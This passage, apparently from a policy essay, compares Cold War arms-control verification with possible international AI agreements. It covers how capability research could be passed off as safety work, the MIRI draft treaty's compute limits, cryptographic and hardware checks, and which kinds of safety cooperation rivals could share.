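The best evidence comes from rockets and satellites, because the same two superpowers negotiated over both. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell the two kinds of rocket apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. The superpowers later limited their missiles in the SALT agreements.

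Military and civilian uses of satellites became harder to tell apart over the same period. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but by then satellites also supported ordinary military operations and commercial services, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Hostility alone can't explain this, because the superpowers signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987.

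Nuclear technology shows why states sometimes accept close inspection. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and an American official argued in 1967 that it was usually impossible to know what went on inside without inspecting it. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only those about nuclear technology. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because warships' heavy guns and armor were easy to recognize, so each state could rely on its own intelligence.

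Only five of the study's cases fall in the dead zone, and scoring a technology as high or low requires judgment from people who already know how the negotiations ended. Three of the six indistinguishable but niche technologies also never came under an agreement, though Vaynman and Volpe think states had other reasons not to limit two of them. The contrast between rockets and satellites is more convincing than the totals.

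### What carries over to safety and capability work

Safety and capability work don't correspond to civilian and military use. A company can do both kinds of work on a civilian chatbot, and an army can do both on an autonomous weapon. So none of the 29 cases directly tests whether rivals could restrict capability work and leave safety work alone.

The four tests of distinguishability are still useful, but safety work does poorly on most of them. It often uses the same chips and training methods as capability work, and a developer can switch from one to the other much faster than a shipyard could turn a cargo ship into a warship. The two are easiest to tell apart in deployment, where a system that monitors an AI agent does a different job from the agent.

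A safety technique can add capability as soon as it works, whatever its inventors intended, whereas a civilian drone becomes a weapon only when someone decides to use it as one. An inspector who knew everything about a project on human feedback might still be unable to say whether it was safety work or capability work, so more inspection doesn't always solve the problem as it can in a nuclear plant.

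The disclosure problem applies more directly to AI. To inspect a safety experiment on a developer's strongest model, an outsider may need to see how the model works and how the developer trained it. That information could expose weaknesses in every product built on the model, including any military ones. Inspecting a test of a monitoring program on old records would reveal less.

Unlike most military secrets, safety research benefits a developer when its rivals use it, because their models become safer. The developer may therefore be happy to publish a technique but still refuse to let anyone see the model it tested the technique on.

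### AI and the arms-control dead zone

In a 2025 chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI differ mostly in software and data, which an observer can't see from outside. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a user could convert a civilian system to military use in hours instead of months. To verify a limit on such systems, inspectors would probably need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the owner uses them. Because so many weapons and businesses will depend on AI, that access could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets far beyond the system under inspection.

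Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. States tolerate its inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's military power.

This prediction relies more on the theory's logic than on its historical record. The 2025 chapter compares AI to electricity, which the 2023 study excluded because it only enhances other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe said most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, where no agreements limit them. But they recognized that states have little to gain from limiting such technologies, so the lack of agreements isn't good evidence that inspection was the obstacle. Rivals might have much more to gain from limiting advanced AI.

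An agreement also doesn't have to regulate everything called AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to limit AI chips and large training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence until it is safe. AI chips are easier to recognize than AI software because they have unusually large, fast memories and specialized circuits. Their supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

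Counting chips requires much less disclosure than reading code. But the MIRI draft also requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Inspectors would work under supervision and couldn't take data away, but they could remember what they had seen. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse this kind of access.

#### Confirming a claim without revealing the rest

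Some technical checks could reduce how much a developer has to disclose. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might one day use one to show that it trained a model on an approved dataset without handing over the model. Bucknall and colleagues also discuss hardware checks that work with any kind of AI chip, so that a state need not reveal how its own chips work. The trusted cluster for re-running jobs, described earlier, is also meant to limit disclosure.

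A simpler version already exists for aircraft. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let other members photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The host country can inspect the aircraft before it takes off. These rules let the host know in advance how much observers will be able to see.

These checks answer part of Vaynman and Volpe's argument, because inspectors may not need to see an algorithm to confirm a fact about it. But much of the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate. They also note that inspectors have to find the chips before any check can work.

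Neither re-running a training job nor checking a cryptographic proof can show that the training was "for safety" unless both sides have already agreed on what counts, such as training on an approved file of dangerous requests paired with refusals. Better technical checks could make AI more like nuclear technology, where states can tolerate close inspection, but the two sides would still have to agree on where safety work ends.

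### Biological defense research

The closest historical case is research on defenses against biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." The same germ can therefore be legal or illegal depending on why a state has it. A laboratory developing a vaccine may need to grow the germ that causes the disease. It may also want to make the strain an attacker would use, to test whether the vaccine would work in an attack.

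Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there. It has no inspection system of its own, and they consider it flawed because states can't reliably verify compliance.

In September 2001, The New York Times reported on three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse and other parts needed to work. Pentagon experts had assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy. The Pentagon also planned to make a form of anthrax that might be more potent, to test whether soldiers' vaccine would protect against it. Officials said all this was defensive and legal, but some in the government thought the projects tested the treaty's limits.

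A few weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have required states to declare such research and open it to inspection. Officials told the newspaper that a significant reason was the need to keep these projects secret. If they were right, the United States gave up the means to detect other countries' violations partly to avoid disclosing its own defensive work.

A foreign government that discovered the Nevada factory could not have told from the equipment whether the Pentagon was studying an attack or preparing one. A rival would face the same problem with an AI company that removes a model's safeguards to test how well it can hack. In both cases, researchers create something dangerous to learn how to defend against it, and an exemption based on purpose requires rivals to trust the researchers' explanation.

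The temptation to abuse such an exemption may be greater in AI because almost every customer wants a more capable model, whereas few want a more potent strain of anthrax. A company with no hostile plan could abuse a safety exemption just to make a better product.

### Distinctions made by rule

If the technology doesn't separate safety work from capability work, an agreement could try to separate them with a rule. How well the rule holds depends largely on what a cheater would gain by passing off forbidden work as permitted.

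#### Separate sites for missiles and space rockets

Missiles and space rockets became distinguishable in the 1970s mostly because of how governments chose to use them, though governments didn't make those choices to help arms control. Military planners wanted missiles to survive an attack, so they put them in hardened underground silos at remote sites. Space agencies wanted to lift heavy loads, so they kept using large liquid-fueled rockets on open launch pads.

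The 1991 START treaty later turned part of this difference into a rule by banning intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites, according to Scher and colleagues. The exemption for space rockets left only a small loophole, because a state that disguised missiles as space rockets would have had to leave them exposed at well-known sites.

AI developers don't have a similar reason to keep safety and capability work apart. They benefit from letting safety researchers use their best models and from putting what those researchers learn into products. A rule separating the two would therefore burden developers in a way the missile rule did not, and they would have a constant incentive to get around it.

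#### Marked military systems

In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a "cartel" to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members could put a cryptographic mark in every military system, run those systems on special chips, or develop them on separate networks. They could also require military systems to explain their decisions in a form that people can check. Members would audit one another, and countries outside the group would have to follow the rules to receive military AI or security guarantees.

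Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical companies supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are large customers for AI and could refuse to buy from companies outside the cartel.

The obvious way to cheat is to leave the mark off. An unmarked system may be civilian or a hidden military one, so inspectors would still have to search for undeclared systems. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel can work only if cheating brings limited and short-lived advantages. They also assume that the first state to reach AGI would not be able to eliminate its adversaries. If a lead in AI could be decisive, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, cheating might be too tempting.

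Cheaters would want to add a safety label that exempts a project from restrictions, whereas they would remove the mark on a military system because it brings restrictions. Inspectors would at least know where to look, because the developer would have declared the project, but they would still have to look inside it to check whether the label was accurate, which brings back the disclosure problem.

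#### Separate facilities for safety research

Rivals could also do safety research in a dedicated facility. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared international computing cluster, modeled on scientific projects such as the International Space Station. It would give researchers enough computing power to study very large models. They could also use it to test the technical checks described above, so that each side had reason to trust the machines.

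A shared facility makes some kinds of cheating harder. If several countries operate the computers together, each can see what the others are doing, so none could easily train a powerful model there in secret. A national facility doesn't offer this protection, even if it is called a safety laboratory.

The facility's size is a problem in either case. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount at which their draft would ban a training run. A facility with 1,000 of these chips would need only about 12 days, so it could break the limit between monthly inspections. A small facility is safer but can't do much research on large models.

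The rule also can't stop researchers from taking knowledge home. Someone working honestly on alignment might discover a better way to train models and then use it there. Bucknall and colleagues also worry that a partner could tamper with the shared equipment or that participants could use the software for capability research. They think the harm from shared software might be small because so many tools for AI research already exist.

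#### Permitted research in the MIRI draft

The treaty drafted by the MIRI researchers would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs of more than 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An international technical body would manage the rules, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

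Limits on computing power wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations would fit under the draft's limit in about two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI, help people train models outside monitored facilities, or produce better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

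The article on restricted research defines such research by its likely effect, regardless of the researcher's purpose. It encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, but it gives no general exemption to alignment research. A project on detecting jailbreaks could probably continue without restriction. A new form of reinforcement learning from human feedback might be restricted if it also made models much more capable. Even if the research were allowed, developers could use the method in runs above 10²² operations only after the technical body had added it to a list of approved techniques.

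This approach avoids the main flaw in the Biological Weapons Convention, because a developer can't escape the restrictions just by declaring good intentions. But someone has to predict a project's effects before it begins, and the measurements of capability externalities described earlier are possible only after a technique exists. The approach could also delay research that the agreement needs, since one proposed condition for lifting the restrictions is a strong field of alignment research with years of success behind it.

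The draft's rules on training contain a more obvious loophole. The technical body may grant exceptions for "safety evaluations," self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Some exceptions could allow supervised training runs above the 10²⁴ limit. Evaluators sometimes train a model further to find out what it could do if misused. If they used the safety-evaluation exception to exceed the limit, they would create the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent, whatever they planned to do with it.

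The American and Chinese vetoes would keep either country from exempting itself. They would also let either one block a useful safety project because it suspected the other's motives, or demand an exception in return for its consent. The loophole would therefore depend more on whether the two governments could agree about each case than on how safety work was defined.

For projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, the draft suggests that auditors from both countries work inside the organization. Other methods include interviewing researchers and checking where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which makes these methods more practical than monitoring everyone who knows how to train a model. An auditor who worked beside a team every day would have a good chance of noticing restricted research falsely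 labeled as safety work, but would also learn a great deal about the team's methods. Many governments would hesitate to give a rival's representative that much access.

Some capability gains from exempt safety research might be tolerable if the agreement still slowed progress enough. Suppose that research produced half of the usual yearly improvement, so that the operations needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 3. The model that takes 10²⁵ operations would then fall within the limit after about four years instead of two. The agreement would have delayed this by two years, but the technical body would still have to keep lowering the limit.

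### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals could also start with safety work that reveals little and adds little capability. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas on the same risks they considered for joint evaluations, such as leaks and sabotage.

| Area | Judgment | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Easier to share | They mostly confirm claims a developer has already made, and seldom make AI more capable |
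| Protocols and best practices | Easier to share | They write down what all sides already know, and nobody needs access to a rival's models |
| Shared infrastructure | Harder | The same computers and software can serve capability research, and partners could tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Harder | They can reveal sensitive information and ways to get better performance from a model |

The easier areas have risks too. Engineers who work together on verification may learn about each other's chips, and one side could insert a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying people to find such flaws. The danger with protocols is more political, since states and companies often try to write international standards that favor themselves.

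Bucknall and colleagues ranked these areas only by the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, and they don't recommend avoiding the harder ones. Some protocols may be easy to agree on because they change very little. Others could be useful, such as standards for protecting models from theft that don't reveal any company's security measures, or a common definition of an AI incident, which would help two governments decide what to report to each other.

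In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries would benefit from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

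A lock also didn't make a bomb more destructive, so the United States lost little if the Soviet Union studied the design and never used it, and inspection was largely unnecessary. The AI tools most like these locks are probably those that work outside the model, such as programs that record an agent's actions or cut off its internet access. A developer could explain how such a program works without revealing how it trained the model. Techniques that make a model more obedient are harder to share on the same terms, because they are part of its training and may also make it more useful.
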